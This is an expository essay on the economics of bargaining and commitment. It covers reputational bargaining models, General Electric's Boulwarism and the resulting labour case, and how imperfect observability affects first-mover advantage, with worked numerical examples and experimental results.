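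These results assume that both players know each other's costs of backing down exactly. Dutta lists some plausible sources of these costs: voters who punish a leader for retreating, an employer who penalises a negotiator, or the loss of face after a public climb-down. Political scientists have found direct evidence in survey experiments that voters punish leaders who retreat. But the prediction depends on the value of k, which nobody could have measured for Tsipras in May 2015.

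### Sending someone else to the table

In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) found that proposers in an Ultimatum Game got a larger share when a delegate made the offer for them, even though the delegate could not serve as a commitment device. Their share rose both when they had to use a delegate and when they could choose whether to use one. The proposers' gain therefore can't be explained by the delegate being bound to fixed instructions.

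The proposer in this game has little need for a commitment device, since the rules already make his offer final, so something else about the delegate must have helped. Refusing an offer to punish a greedy proposer may also hurt the delegate, which could make the responder hesitate. Whatever the reason, people can gain by negotiating through agents even when the agents don't bind them to anything, so the popularity of agents is weak evidence that Schelling's device works.

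Delegation worked less well for responders, whose share fell when they used a delegate and the proposer could not observe the arrangement. Fershtman and Gneezy explain that proposers thought a delegate would be more willing to accept a tough offer. Handing over the decision therefore made the responder's threat to refuse less credible.

### General Electric's firm offer

The best-documented attempt by a large company to bargain in this way began about a decade before Schelling's essay. After a damaging strike in 1946, General Electric agreed to terms that it later called a debacle. Lemuel Boulware, a vice president, then devised a new approach that critics named Boulwarism. Judge Irving Kaufman described it at length in his federal appeals court opinion in *National Labor Relations Board v. General Electric Company* (Kaufman, 1969).

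The company asked its local managers what workers wanted, worked out what it could afford, and made what it called a "fair, firm offer", holding nothing back for later bargaining. It said it would change the offer if the union produced facts the company had overlooked, but not merely because the union disagreed or went on strike. It then marketed the offer much like one of its products, using plant newspapers, letters, radio and television to reach its workers and the public.

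*Boulwareism and Good Faith Collective Bargaining*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, suggests that the method could achieve the same results as ordinary haggling with less effort. In ordinary wage talks, both sides often start with figures they know are absurd and end at a middle figure they could have predicted.

General Electric's offer also committed the company in nearly every way that Schelling described. The company staked its reputation on the offer by publicizing it. It made substantially the same offer to more than a hundred unions and to workers without one, so a concession to any union would have raised awkward questions elsewhere. In 1960, it began paying the proposed wage increase to unrepresented workers before its largest union had agreed to anything. That union, the International Union of Electrical, Radio and Machine Workers, represented about 70,000 of the company's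 250,000 employees. When its negotiators received the offer on 29 August, they asked the company to delay the publicity so that the company's position would not freeze before they could suggest changes, but the company went ahead the next day.

On 28 September, a union negotiator proposed moving some of the money already set aside for wages and income support into unemployment benefits, at no extra cost to the company. General Electric's chief negotiator, Philip Moore, replied that after telling the employees that this was the final offer, "we would look ridiculous to change it at this late date". The company had committed itself to the offer to avoid paying more, but the commitment also kept it from dividing the same money in a way that might have suited the workers better.

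The strike began on 2 October. On 22 October, the union gave in completely and signed a short agreement before it had seen the full contract. The firm offer had worked as a bargaining tactic, but only after a three-week strike. It is hard to say how much of the victory came from the commitment, because General Electric had other advantages and might have won by haggling. Many of its employees were supervisors or managers who could keep working, and during the strike the company bypassed the union's national leaders and urged local branches to return to work.

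The union had also complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the duty to bargain in good faith. American law does not require either side to make a concession, but in *General Electric Co* (1964) the Board's majority found that the company had bargained in bad faith. It objected that General Electric had "consciously placed itself in a position where it could not give unfettered consideration" to the union's proposals. The majority treated the company's inability to reconsider, which makes a committed bargainer so effective in the models, as evidence against it.

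The majority said it was judging all of the company's conduct, including its refusal to provide cost figures, its approaches to local branches and its campaign to discredit the union among the members. One board member, Howard Jenkins, agreed that much of this was unlawful but thought the majority had gone too far on the firm offer. He saw nothing wrong with deciding on a position in advance, saying so and refusing to move. He pointed out that unions did much the same when they asked every employer in an area to sign the same standard contract.

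The appeals court sided with the board in October 1969. According to LexPlug's *National Labor Relations Board v. General Electric Company*, a brief of the case, an employer breaks the law when it combines a take-it-or-leave-it stance with publicity that locks it into its first offer and belittles the union's role. An employer could therefore still hold firm, but could not bind itself to an offer the way General Electric had. The ruling came nine years after the strike, and by then the company and the union had signed two more contracts.

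## Obstinate bargainers and those who imitate them

Ben and Ann are dividing $10, and Ben says he must have $6. He may be unable to take less because of a bet, a promise to people he represents, or his temperament. He may also be pretending, in which case he would rather take $4 than lose the deal. If Ann can't tell, she can hold out and see whether he gives in. But she loses something by waiting, and Ben can also wait for her to give in.

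*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) works out how such a contest should go. In its model, each player has a small probability, z, of being obstinate. An obstinate player always demands the same share, accepts any offer at least that large and refuses anything smaller, so his demand is an ultimatum. All other players are flexible, meaning they care only about how much they get and how soon. Each player knows z and his own type, but not the other player's type. A flexible player can therefore imitate an obstinate one by making the same demand and sticking to it.

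The imitation has to be exact. If Ben demands $6 and later says he would take $5.50, he reveals that he is flexible, because an obstinate player would never say that. Ann may still be obstinate as far as he knows, so she has good reason to keep demanding her own $6. Abreu and Gul proved that if both players can make offers frequently, the first to reveal his flexibility does about as badly as if he had accepted the other's demand. This holds no matter whose turn it is to make an offer or how often each player can make one. Once both have made their demands, they only have to decide when to give in.

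### A war of attrition

Game theorists call this a war of attrition, a contest in which holding out hurts both sides and the first to quit loses. Suppose Ann and Ben each demand $6, each has a 5 per cent chance of being obstinate, and money loses value to both of them at a rate of 10 per cent a week. Ann can give in and get $4 now, or wait in the hope of getting $6.

A flexible Ben can't plan to give in on a date that Ann can predict. If she expected him to give in on Friday, she would not give in during the days just before, so he would gain nothing by waiting through them and should give in earlier. In equilibrium, each player gives in at an unpredictable time and is indifferent between giving in now and waiting a little longer.

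In *Reputational Bargaining*, a survey of the research that followed, Fanning and Wolitzky (2020) derive the rate of concession from this indifference. Each week Ann waits, she loses 40 cents in interest on the $4 she could have now. If Ben gives in, she gets $6, a gain of $2. The loss and the gain balance if Ben gives in at a rate of 0.2 a week, since 0.2 times $2 is 40 cents. Ann would do better to quit at once if he conceded more slowly, and she would certainly wait if he conceded faster.

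The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let player i demand a share a_i of the pie and player j demand a_j, and let j discount the future at rate r_j. Waiting costs j r_j(1 − a_i) per unit of time. If i concedes, j gains the difference between a_j and 1 − a_i, which is a_i + a_j − 1. For j to be indifferent, i must therefore concede at the rate

λ_i = r_j(1 − a_i) / (a_i + a_j − 1).

Ben's rate of concession thus depends on Ann's impatience, not his own. The more she dislikes waiting, the more often he has to concede to make waiting worth her while.

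Ann sees a rate of 0.2 without knowing which kind of Ben she faces. Obstinate players never concede, so the flexible ones do all the conceding, and the longer Ben holds out, the likelier it is that he is obstinate. His reputation, meaning the probability that Ann gives to his being obstinate, starts at z and grows exponentially at the rate λ:

| Weeks | Chance that neither has given in | Ben's reputation if he has held out |
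|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5% |
| 5 | 14% | 14% |
| 10 | 2% | 37% |
| 14 | 0.4% | 82% |
| 15 | 0.25% | 100% |

After about 15 weeks (−ln z divided by λ), every flexible player has conceded. One pair in 400 is still bargaining, and both players in it are obstinate, so they will never agree.

Both players' reputations for obstinacy must reach 100 per cent at the same moment. Suppose Ann became certain that Ben was obstinate while he was still unsure about her. If she was flexible, she would give in immediately, and Ben, expecting this, would have stopped conceding shortly beforehand. But she was waiting only because he was conceding at a steady rate, so this cannot happen in equilibrium. An ordinary war of attrition, with no obstinate players, has many equilibria, but this condition leaves only one when either player might be obstinate.

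A flexible player in this example is willing to concede at the start, so he can't expect more than the $4 he would get by conceding then. Ann and Ben each expect $4 of the $10, and delay destroys the other $2 on average. They could have had $5 each by splitting the money evenly on the first day.

A truly obstinate player does slightly worse still. On the same figures he expects $3.96, because he keeps waiting after 15 weeks, when only another obstinate player could be left. If a flexible Ann had known from the start that he was obstinate, she would have accepted $4 and he would have received $6. His obstinacy gains him nothing here because flexible players make the same demand and Ann treats them all alike.

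### When the two sides differ

If Ann and Ben are not identical, one of them would normally reach a reputation of 100 per cent sooner. Fanning and Wolitzky describe this as a race. The player who would lose has to give in at the start with some probability. If that player does not give in then, that player's reputation jumps by just enough for both to reach 100 per cent at the same time.

Suppose Ann becomes more patient, so that money loses value to her at only 5 per cent a week. Ben now needs to concede at only half his former rate to keep her waiting, so he would take 30 weeks to build the reputation that she builds in 15. He therefore gives in at once with probability 78 per cent. If he doesn't, his reputation jumps from 5 to 22 per cent and the war begins. A flexible Ann now expects $5.55, and a flexible Ben still expects $4.

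A player also does better in the race if he is more likely to be obstinate, or if he demands less. The effect of the demand is surprising, since a greedy rock wins the most when the other side recognises it. Suppose Ann and Ben are equally impatient again and Ann demands half the money. The formula gives the following chances that Ben backs down immediately, depending on what he demands and on how common obstinate players are:

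| Ben demands | 1 in 20 obstinate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 45% | 75% | 94% |
| $7 | 70% | 94% | over 99% |
| $8 | 83% | 98% | over 99% |
| $9 | 91% | over 99% | over 99% |

When Ben demands $9, Ann can get only $1 by giving in, so she loses very little by waiting. Ben has to concede at a rate of just 2.5 per cent a week to keep her waiting, compared with 12.5 per cent for her, so his reputation for obstinacy hardly grows. A flexible Ben therefore usually takes the $5 at once. If one player in 20 is obstinate, even a Ben who will never accept less than $9 expects only about $4.98, because he has to wait so long for Ann to give in.

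The chances rise towards certainty from left to right because the race lasts longer when obstinate players are rarer. Both reputations grow exponentially, so in a long enough race the faster-growing one makes up any fixed head start. If the odds that Ann is obstinate are one in a million and Ben's are one in 100,000, he begins with ten times her reputation. But if he demands $7 and she demands $5, he would still need 77 weeks and she would need only 55, so he would lose.

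### Why patience decides in the end

So far, each player has had only one obstinate type to imitate. Abreu and Gul also let the obstinate types make many different demands, so that a flexible player can choose which of them to copy. Ann then has a demand that is safe against anything Ben might ask for. With her discount rate written r_A and his r_B, it is

r_B / (r_A + r_B).

Suppose Ann demands this share, a_A, and Ben answers with an incompatible demand, a_B. Their concession rates have the same denominator, so we can compare the numerators. Ann's is r_B(1 − a_A), which for this demand equals r_A × a_A. Ben's is r_A(1 − a_B). Because the demands are incompatible, 1 − a_B is less than a_A, so Ben's rate is lower and he loses the race. When obstinate players are rare enough, he concedes at once almost every time.

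Ben can protect himself in the same way by demanding r_A / (r_A + r_B). The two safe shares add up to one, so neither player can get much more than their own share, and almost nothing can be lost to delay. If Ann and Ben are equally patient, they split the money evenly. If Ann is half as impatient as Ben, she gets two-thirds. The economist Ariel Rubinstein had reached the same division in 1982 with a model in which two players take turns making offers and there are no obstinate types.

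This answers part of the worry about rocks. If nobody can tell a rock from an imitator, each side can pose as a rock, and does best by posing as one with a moderate demand. Because both sides can do this, neither gets the advantage it would have had if it were the only one posing. Abreu and Gul's result doesn't depend on which obstinate demands are more common, as long as nearly every demand occurs and obstinate Anns and obstinate Bens become rare at comparable rates.

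Both conditions matter. If $6 is the only obstinate demand that either player can imitate, making obstinate players rarer only prolongs the war. If one player in a million is obstinate, the war can last 69 weeks, and a flexible player still expects $4. Abreu and Gul point out that such ties are exceptional, since almost any difference in patience or demand would break them. The more serious limitation is that obstinate players may have to be very rare. When Ben asks for only a little more than half and one player in 20 is obstinate, he is more likely to fight than to back down.

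### When only one side can pass for a rock

The advantage survives if only one side can pass as obstinate. Fanning and Wolitzky trace this result to a 1991 textbook by Roger Myerson. Suppose Ben might be the obstinate type who always insists on $9, while everybody knows that Ann is flexible. Ann has no reputation for obstinacy and can never build one. She will hold out only if she believes Ben is about to stop insisting, and each time he doesn't stop, she grows more convinced that he never will. When offers are frequent, she gives in almost immediately and Ben gets nearly $9, even if he is less patient than Ann and very unlikely to be obstinate.

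Smaller differences in reputation have smaller effects. In a 1999 variant by the economist Shinsuke Kambe, both players start out flexible, but each may become stuck on a demand after making it. They agree at once on the demands that would produce a tie in the race. For equally patient players, those demands depend on the logarithms of the two probabilities of getting stuck. If Ben has a 10 per cent chance of getting stuck and Ann has a 1 per cent chance, he gets two-thirds. If his chance is one in 100,000 and hers is one in a million, he is still ten times as likely to get stuck, but he gets only about 55 per cent.

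A good alternative to agreement can also make it useless to pose as obstinate. Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel examined bargainers who can leave for something better than an obstinate opponent would give them. If Ben demands $9 and Ann can get $3 elsewhere, she will leave if he convinces her that he will never move. A flexible Ben therefore has no reason to try, and the two bargain as if there were no obstinate players. Fanning and Wolitzky note that this argument is much weaker when players can imitate obstinate players who make moderate demands, because a moderate demand may leave Ann more than she could get elsewhere.

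All of these results also assume that the players correctly anticipate each other's behaviour. In 2012 Alexander Wolitzky worked out what a player can be sure of getting if he assumes only that his opponent is rational and knows the probability, z, that the player will become committed. He can guarantee himself 1/(1 − ln z) of the pie, which is a quarter when z is 5 per cent and an eighth when it is one in 1,000. To do so, he has to demand that share at the start and raise the demand over time to make up for any delay. A quarter is substantial for someone who is probably bluffing, but it is only half of what equally patient players get in Abreu and Gul's limit.

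### What people do when a computer may be the rock

Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, tested Abreu and Gul's model in the laboratory. Both participants first named their demands at the same time. The demands then stayed fixed, and either participant could give in at any moment. In the main treatments, a participant faced either another person or a computer that would never move from a set demand, and did not know which. In a control treatment, the opponent was always a person.

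Participants made the computer's demand more often when they might be facing a computer than in the control treatment, evidently because they saw that they could gain by being mistaken for one. Many still asked for an even split, however, and disputes lasted longer than the theory predicts. Because the experimenters planted the obstinate players, the experiment is evidence that people will imitate such players when told about them, but it can't show how common they are in ordinary bargaining.

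Embrey and colleagues also found evidence of complementary types. If some players insist on 60 per cent, their complements ask for 40. In 2003, Dilip Abreu and Rajiv Sethi had given an evolutionary reason to expect both. In their model, flexibility puts players at a slight disadvantage because it takes more sophisticated behaviour, so obstinate players never die out. Any population with players who insist on a certain share must also contain players who ask for exactly what remains. The modest players' demands never conflict with those of the greedy ones, and their presence makes it harder for still greedier players to invade.

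The many demands for half suggest that people may come to the laboratory with their own idea of what an obstinate bargainer would demand. In 1979, Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf had pairs of people divide the chances of winning a prize by exchanging offers and messages before a deadline. When the prize was worth the same to both, they always divided the chances equally. When it was worth three times as much to one of them, agreements clustered around either equal chances or a 75 per cent chance for the person with the smaller prize, which made their expected winnings equal. Fanning and Wolitzky suggest that people commit to demands they consider fair. With two plausible standards of fairness, each side could insist on the one that favoured it, and some pairs never agreed.

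Roth and Malouf's participants also changed their demands by small amounts without then giving in completely, which a player in Abreu and Gul's model cannot do. This haggling is easier to explain with Dutta's model, where each player knows how much the other would lose by backing down. In some of its equilibria, the players start with extreme demands and soften them from round to round.

A more recent experiment by Jack Fanning and Andrew Kloosterman fits the theory better. One participant made all the offers, as in the Ultimatum Game, but could make another after every refusal, with no final round. Most pairs came close to agreeing immediately on an even split, a more equal result than is usual with only one offer. Myerson's argument would explain this if responders can pass for people who insist on half. Fanning and Wolitzky consider it a wide open question whether any of these models can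 predict the outcomes of real negotiations.

### Ultimatums that may be bluffs

Many bargainers can not only hold out but also threaten to take the dispute to a court, an arbitrator or a battlefield. Ekmekci and Zhang (2024), in *Reputational Bargaining with External Resolution Opportunities*, added such threats to Abreu and Gul's model. In their version, obstinate players have a justified claim, which would win in court against an unjustified one. A justified player gets chances to go to court at random times and uses the first one to issue a final ultimatum. An unjustified player can issue the same ultimatum as a bluff. The other side must then yield or let the case go ahead.

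Suppose Ann and Ben have each demanded $6, so that $2 is in dispute, and only Ann can issue ultimatums. Contesting one costs Ben 40 cents. If the court never favours a bluffer, contesting a bluff gains him $2 before that cost. He is therefore indifferent between contesting and giving in when one ultimatum in five is a bluff. In equilibrium, an unjustified Ann bluffs just often enough to keep the proportion at one in five. She stops bluffing once Ben's reputation is so high that he would probably contest the ultimatum and win.

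Being able to issue ultimatums may slow the growth of Ann's reputation. A justified Ann would issue one at the first opportunity, so every week without an ultimatum is evidence that she has no case. Ekmekci and Zhang found that the ability to issue ultimatums can help an unjustified player only when her initial reputation is neither very low nor very high, and that in some cases it never helps.

When justified players are very rare, the ability to go to court never helps and can hurt. With a rich set of possible demands, patience again determines how the pie is divided, as long as opportunities to go to court arrive more slowly than Ann discounts the future. If they arrive faster, their arrival rate replaces her discount rate in the formula. Suppose she and Ben both discount at 10 per cent a week and a justified Ann would get an opportunity about every three weeks, a rate of 0.3 a week. Her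 share falls from half to 0.1/(0.3 + 0.1), or a quarter.

Several American states forbid lawyers to threaten criminal charges during settlement talks, partly because such threats seem to give the side making them an unfair advantage. On Ekmekci and Zhang's analysis, a lawyer with a weak case might sometimes be better off under such a ban, because nobody could draw conclusions from his not making the threat.

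Other threats can have the opposite effect. In *'Take it or Leave it' Offers*, a player can threaten to leave the table unless the other side accepts his demand, and flexible players can again imitate obstinate ones who would really leave. When only one player can make this threat, the outcome is unique and efficient, and bargaining power shifts towards him.

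## Commitments that the other side sees late, dimly or at a cost

In Abreu and Gul's model, Ann always hears Ben's demand and only has to guess whether he means it. But Ben may really be unable to take less than $9 and still gain nothing from the commitment, because Ann finds out too late, gets the figure wrong or doesn't bother to check. Schelling warned that a buyer who stakes his reputation on a price makes "a needless surrender of flexibility" unless the seller can see and understand what he has done.

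### Bargaining by letter

In Schelling's "cross my heart" culture, the first firm offer wins as long as everyone can hear it. Schelling then supposed that people had to bargain by letter. A letter binds its writer when he signs it, but the other party learns of it only when it arrives. Ben may therefore sign his own letter before Ann's reaches him. If both have sworn to take no less than $9 of the $10, neither can back down and there is no deal.

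Suppose the post takes two days and Ann signs on Wednesday. Her letter reaches Ben on Friday and crosses with any letter he signs after Monday and before Friday. If each signs at a random moment in the same ten days, their letters cross 36 per cent of the time. With a one-day post they cross 19 per cent of the time, and with messages that take an hour, less than 1 per cent. But if both know that the first letter wins, both will want to sign at the first opportunity, and then even an hour's delay is enough for the letters to cross.

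Schelling concluded that each party has to allow for the chance that the other has signed or soon will. This gives Ann a reason to hold back. It gives Ben the same reason, though, and if she expects him to hold back, she should sign. The delay has turned a game that the first mover was sure to win into something close to Chicken. (Someone known to be out of reach of the post may have an advantage, since no letter can deter him from signing.)

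The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn remarked that a driver in a game of Chicken can win by throwing his steering wheel out of the window if the other driver is watching. The move is dangerous if the other driver isn't watching or does the same thing. Kahn compared international crises to Chicken in his book *On Escalation*. In a passage that The New York Review of Books quoted in 1965, he worried that governments might learn only after peace had failed that they could not stand firm on incompatible positions.

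### A signal that is wrong one time in a hundred

Ben may learn of Ann's commitment in time but misread it. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even a small chance of such an error eliminates the advantage of moving first.

His example has two players with two options each, S and C. The letters come from Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied firms that choose their output in turn, and Augustin Cournot, who studied firms that choose at the same time. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, gives the payoffs, with Ann as the leader and her payoff first:

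| | Ben plays S | Ben plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Ann plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Ben does best by matching Ann's move, and Ann always wants Ben to play S. If Ben can't see her move, C earns her one point more than S whatever he does, so she plays C, he matches it, and they get 4 each. If he can see her move, she plays S and he matches it, which gives him 2 and her 5, one point more than she gets when her move is hidden.

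Now suppose Ben misreads her move one time in a hundred. Then there is no equilibrium in which Ann always plays S and Ben copies whatever he sees. In an equilibrium, Ben's expectations are correct, so he would know that Ann had played S. If he saw a C, he would know it was an error and would do better to play S anyway. But if he plays S whatever he sees, Ann can switch to C and get 6.

Only one equilibrium remains if neither player randomises. Ben expects C and plays C whatever he sees, and Ann, who can't influence him, plays C too. The argument works equally well if he misreads her only one time in a million. If Ben saw perfectly, a C would prove that Ann had departed from the plan, but with any chance of error he can attribute it to a misreading.

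Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, state the general result that if the follower has a single best reply to every move, the equilibria without randomising are exactly those of the game where both players choose at the same time.

### What the error does to a demand for $9

In the Nash demand game, the same result is less damaging to Ann than it first appears. Suppose Ben sometimes misreads her slip and could mistake any figure for any other. If he expects her to write $5, he treats any other reading as an error and writes $5, so her best choice is to write $5. If he expects $9, he writes $1 whatever he sees, so her best choice is $9. All eleven ways of dividing the whole $10 are equilibria again, including the one Ann wants, but she can't bring it about by writing $9 first.

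All this depends on Ben being certain of Ann's move before he looks. Suppose instead that one Ann in 100 is a rock that always writes $9, while Ben expects the others to write $5. He misreads one slip in 100 and is equally likely to see any of the ten wrong figures. In 10,000 games, he will see "$9" about 99 times because a rock wrote it and about ten times because he misread a $5. He therefore responds to "$9" by writing $1, which gets him a dollar for certain, because writing $5 would get him only about 45 cents on average.

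The other Anns can then write $9 too. Ben will give way 99 times in 100, so they have no reason to keep writing $5. A few known rocks are enough to restore the first mover's advantage here, because Ben can no longer dismiss an unwelcome reading as a mistake.

### Van Damme and Hurkens's reply

Ann can also create doubt herself by occasionally playing the wrong move. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, pointed out that Bagwell's claim depends on ignoring equilibria in which players randomise. When the error is small, his game always has such an equilibrium close to the outcome under perfect observation.

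If Ben misreads Ann's move 1 per cent of the time, Ann plays S 99 per cent of the time in equilibrium. In 10,000 games, she plays S 9,900 times, and Ben misreads 99 of those moves as C. She plays C 100 times, and he reads 99 of those correctly. So when he sees a C, it is equally likely to be real or a misreading. Playing S then gets him 2 or 3 and playing C gets him 1 or 4, so both average 2.5. He can therefore choose at random, and in equilibrium he plays S about 49 per cent of the time after seeing a C. After seeing an S, which is almost certainly real, he always plays S.

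With those odds, Ann is indifferent as well. If she plays S, Ben answers with S about 99.5 per cent of the time, which gives her 3 + 2 × 0.995, or 4.99. If she plays C, he answers with S about 49.5 per cent of the time, which gives her 4 + 2 × 0.495, also 4.99. The error lowers her payoff by a hundredth of a point, compared with a whole point in Bagwell's equilibrium.

Huck and Müller give formulas for this equilibrium, which produce these results for larger errors:

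| Ben misreads | Ann plays S | Ben plays S after seeing C | Ann's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 49% | 4.99 |
| 10% | 90% | 38% | 4.88 |
| 20% | 80% | 17% | 4.67 |
| 25% | 75% | 0% | 4.50 |

The equilibrium disappears once Ben misreads more than a quarter of Ann's moves, because even if he copied every signal, she would do better by playing C and hoping that he misread it. Turocy's calculations show the same limit and a third equilibrium at low error rates, in which Ann hardly ever plays S.

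Ann has no positive reason to play C exactly once in a hundred games, and Ben has none to toss a slightly weighted coin. Each is indifferent between their options, and only if the other randomises at the right rate. Van Damme and Hurkens defend the equilibrium with a formal theory of how players choose among several equilibria, under which they choose this one. Schlag and Oechsler, in *Loss of Commitment?*, compared various processes by which players might learn or evolve towards an equilibrium. Only one process always led to the outcome favourable to the leader. The others could end with both players choosing C, and typically did, even when the error was tiny.

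The problem also exists with more players. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) shows that particular outcomes that hold when players see commitments perfectly may not hold when there is a small error in what they see, but that at least one nearly always does. The exceptions are games whose payoffs contain special coincidences.

### What followers did in Berlin

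Huck and Müller ran a version of Bagwell's game at Humboldt University in early 1998. Leaders wrote their choice on a sticker inside an envelope. Players then drew numbered chips from an urn to determine whether the signal on the outside would be true. Followers had to reply before opening the envelope. If both played S, the leader earned 4.80 marks and the follower 2.40. If both played C, they earned 3.20 and 4.80. Nobody met the same partner twice.

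The number of leaders who played S changed as follows:

| Session | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| No error, 5 rounds | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% error, 5 rounds | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% error, 5 rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10% error, 10 rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

When the signal had a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, beginners behaved somewhat as Bagwell's equilibrium predicts. With practice, most leaders committed to S and gained by it, because followers trusted the signal. Followers who saw an S answered with C only 16 times in more than 200, whereas in Bagwell's equilibrium they would have done so every time.

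Oddly, the session with no error showed no improvement. Huck and Müller attribute this to boredom, because they saw players who clearly understood the game try something different for the sake of it. The envelopes and chips apparently kept the others interested.

It is less clear that the players had found van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium. Over all the rounds with errors, followers who saw a C answered with S about 14 per cent of the time, against the 49 or 38 per cent that the formulas require. They had good reason to trust a C, because leaders played it much more often than in the equilibrium. The simplest explanation is that followers believed what they saw and leaders noticed that they did. The journal version, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), covers four levels of signal quality and also finds no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

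### Paying to look

A follower may be able to see the leader's move perfectly, but only at a small cost. *The fragility of commitment* (Morgan and Várdy, 2013) showed that in many standard games, however small that cost is, the players' equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the follower could not see the move at all.

Pelosse gives the reason in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*. If the leader doesn't randomise, a follower in equilibrium already knows what the leader has done and won't pay to confirm it. Take Schelling's house buyer, who has bet that he will not pay more than $16,000, and suppose the seller must pay a lawyer $50 to check the contract. If she is sure that he has made the bet, she saves the $50 and accepts $16,000. A buyer who foresees this doesn't need to bet, but the seller can foresee that too, so she has no reason to be sure that he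 has.

Schelling's buyer could avoid the difficulty by paying for a certified copy and showing it to the seller, so it matters a good deal who pays for her to see it.

In Bagwell's small game, randomising helps again. Suppose Ben must give up 0.01 points to see Ann's move. If she plays C one time in a hundred, catching her gets him 4 instead of 3, so looking gains him 0.01 points on average, exactly what he gives up. Suppose he looks half the time and otherwise plays S. Ann then gets 5 by playing S. If she plays C, she gets 4 when he looks and 6 when he doesn't, which also averages 5, so she does as well as she would if Ben could look without giving up any points.

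This doesn't contradict Morgan and Várdy's *The Fragility of Commitment*, whose examples include firms choosing quantities or prices. A firm that can fine-tune its output will generally have one best output for any given chance that its rival is looking. It therefore won't randomise, so its rival has nothing to learn by looking.

Morgan and Várdy also found that commitment regains its value if players are not fully rational. When people make mistakes, even if they make costly ones less often, a follower can't be sure what the leader has done, and looking may be worth the money. Pelosse argues that commitment can also keep its value if followers can buy slightly better information instead of choosing between perfect information and none. His proof requires the leader to randomise and assumes that false signals follow the same odds as her real choices, which is a rather special kind of error.

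### An ultimatum that arrives blurred

In many disputes, the claimant makes a demand by taking an action, and the other side has to judge how much that action takes from them. Wolitzky (2022), in *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, gives the example of an installation on a contested island, which may be meant for civilian or military use. A regulator deciding whether to close a factory may have only a rough idea of how much it will pollute.

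Wolitzky's model is an Ultimatum Game in which Ben sees Ann's claim only imprecisely before he accepts or rejects it. If he accepts, she gets what she actually claimed. Ann can also claim more than $10, which would leave Ben worse off than no deal, as a contract with a harmful hidden clause might. This possibility doesn't matter in the ordinary Ultimatum Game, because Ben would see such a claim and refuse it.

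If Ben accepted whatever he saw, Ann would claim more than $10 and he would regret accepting, so he has to reject claims that look too high. If Ann claimed only $9 and Ben expected this, he would accept whatever his blurred impression was, because $1 is better than nothing, and she would then raise her claim. He can be willing both to accept and to reject only if she claims exactly $10, which leaves him nothing either way.

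Wolitzky proves that every equilibrium in which Ben ever accepts has this form. In the best of them, Ben accepts if the claim he sees is no higher than a certain cut-off, and rejects it otherwise. (There are also equilibria in which Ann claims too much and Ben always refuses, which Wolitzky sets aside as uninteresting.)

To find the cut-off, treat the pie as 1 and call Ann's claim x. Let F(s\*|x) be the probability that what Ben sees is at or below the cut-off s\*. Ann's average payoff is x × F(s\*|x). A slightly larger claim gets her more when Ben accepts but makes acceptance less likely, and at her best claim these effects cancel. Since her best claim must be 1, the condition is

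F(s\*|1) + F_x(s\*|1) = 0,

where F_x, which is negative, is the rate at which acceptance falls as the claim rises.

If the error follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation θ, the condition becomes Φ(z) = φ(z)/θ. Here z is the distance from 1 to the cut-off, measured in standard deviations, φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ is the area under it to the left of z. If θ is 0.1, which is $1 in a $10 pie, z is about 1.69. Ben then accepts anything that looks like $11.69 or less and rejects about 4.5 per cent of the time.

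Ann can check that $10 is her best claim. If she raised it to $10.10, she would gain ten cents about 95 per cent of the time, or about 9.5 cents on average. But her chance of acceptance would fall by about 0.95 percentage points, which on a $10 claim costs her the same amount.

The same condition gives these results for other amounts of blur:

| Standard deviation of the error | Ben's cut-off | Chance of conflict | Ann's average |
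|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $10.27 | 0.3% | $9.97 |
| $1 | $11.69 | 4.5% | $9.55 |
| $5 | $12.59 | 30% | $6.98 |
| $10 | $6.97 | 62% | $3.81 |

Ann had claimed exactly $10 in the cases Ben rejected, as in those he accepted. He knows this, but he still rejects some of the time because she would claim more if he always accepted. Both could do better if she could claim $9.99 and prove it to him.

Ann can't solve this by telling Ben what she has claimed, since she would say the same thing whatever she had claimed. A payment he can see helps if it is large enough. If her hidden claims could cost him at most $5 more than the whole pie, she can claim that maximum and openly pay him $5. He then loses nothing by accepting, and they can avoid conflict altogether. A smaller payment doesn't help, because she can recover it through a larger hidden claim.

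### Why the ultimatum survives the blur

As the error shrinks, conflict becomes rare and Ann's average approaches $10, the same result as in the ordinary Ultimatum Game. Bagwell's argument implies a sudden loss instead, but Wolitzky explains that it doesn't apply here because Bagwell assumed that the follower has a single best reply. When Ann claims the whole pie, Ben has two, accepting and rejecting, because he gets nothing either way. He can therefore reject a claim that looks too high without believing that Ann has really asked for more than $10.

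This reason is fragile because it depends on Ben being exactly indifferent. If his liking for a deal varies a little, from causes unrelated to Ann's claim, he hardly ever is. The only equilibrium without randomising then has Ann claiming as much as she can and Ben accepting only if he happens to like the deal enough to make up for it. A different small change supports Wolitzky's preferred equilibrium. If what Ben sees also matters slightly to him in itself, as when a factory's first month of pollution helps to determine its second, the game has a single equilibrium close to the one in the table.

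Allowing for responders who turn down small shares would probably change the size of Ann's claim more than the logic. She would claim only up to the point where Ben was indifferent between accepting and refusing, and he would still sometimes refuse because he couldn't see her claim clearly.

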